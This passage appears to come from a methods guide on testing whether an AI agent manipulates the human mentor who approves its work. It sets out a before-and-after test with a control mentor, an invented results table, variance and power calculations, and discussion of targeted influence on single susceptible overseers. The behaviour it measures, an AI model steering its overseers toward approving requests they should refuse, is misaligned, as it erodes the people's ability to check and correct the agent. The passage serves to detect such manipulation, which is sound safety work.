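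1. Before the agent starts, write a set of questions with known right answers. Include requests that the mentor should refuse and requests that it should approve, so that a mentor who has become better informed doesn't look the same as one who now approves everything.
2. Put the questions to the mentor and to a control mentor with the same training and the same job. In designs where the mentor's answer takes effect immediately, ask on paper or in a simulator.
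3. Let the mentor work with the agent for a fixed period. The control mentor does similar work without the agent and doesn't see its output.
4. Ask both mentors the same questions again, in a new order and with the surface details changed. Keep the questions and answers away from the agent.
5. Have someone mark the answers without knowing who gave them or when.
6. Subtract the control mentor's change from the mentor's change. This removes the effects of time, practice and seeing the questions twice, to the extent that they affect both mentors equally.

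Here is an invented result for 200 requests that a sound mentor should refuse.

| | Wrongly approved before | Wrongly approved after | Changed from refuse to approve | Changed from approve to refuse | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor who worked with the agent | 20 | 48 | 34 | 6 | +14 points |
| Control mentor | 20 | 26 | 14 | 8 | +3 points |

The estimated influence is 14 − 3 = 11 percentage points. Each mentor's net change has a variance equal to the share of answers that changed, minus the square of the net change, divided by the number of questions:

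mentor with the agent: (0.20 − 0.14²) / 200 = 0.00090

control mentor: (0.11 − 0.03²) / 200 = 0.00055

The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two variances, about 3.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 18.5 points. The test detected a change, but its size is uncertain.

With only 50 questions, the same percentages would give an interval from about −4 to 26 points, which includes zero. If answers change as often as they do in the table, the test needs about 190 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 11 points, and about 900 for an effect of 5 points. Smith and colleagues report a similar limit: with 100 runs per group, their design can reliably detect only differences of roughly 13 to 25 points or more for a single pair of models.

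These intervals account for variation between questions but not between mentors. Suppose each mentor's error rate also drifts between the two rounds for reasons unrelated to the agent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one mentor on each side, the standard error rises to about 8 points, and the 11-point difference could easily be chance. If ten mentors on each side answer 20 questions each, the total is still 200 questions per side, but the standard error falls to about 4.4 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 20. Recruiting more mentors is therefore better than asking one mentor more questions. A team with only one mentor can instead run the questions several times before the agent starts, to measure how much that person's answers vary without its influence.

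Targeted influence like that found by Williams and colleagues can be hard to see in a group average. If one mentor in 50 is susceptible and that mentor's error rate rises by 50 percentage points, the average rises by only one point, so the tester should also look at each mentor separately. If each mentor answers 20 questions, a 50-point rise is a net change of ten answers, which would stand out because ordinary variation is about two. At a rate of one in 50, the group needs 149 mentors to have a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible person. If the agent will work with one particular person, the tester should test that person, because other people may not be susceptible in the same way.

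The test measures how much mentors change, but not what in the agent causes the change. It can help to add a third group of mentors who work with an agent trained without the suspected incentive, for example with decoupled approval. If both groups that work with agents change by the same amount, the influence is probably a side effect.

In the running example, once the agent has filed ten reports, one question about the shortcut is enough to detect the change in the mentor. Before that, no number of such questions will show that the mentor is about to change. The tester therefore has to repeat the questions while the agent is working, often enough to catch a change before the mentor's answers do much harm.
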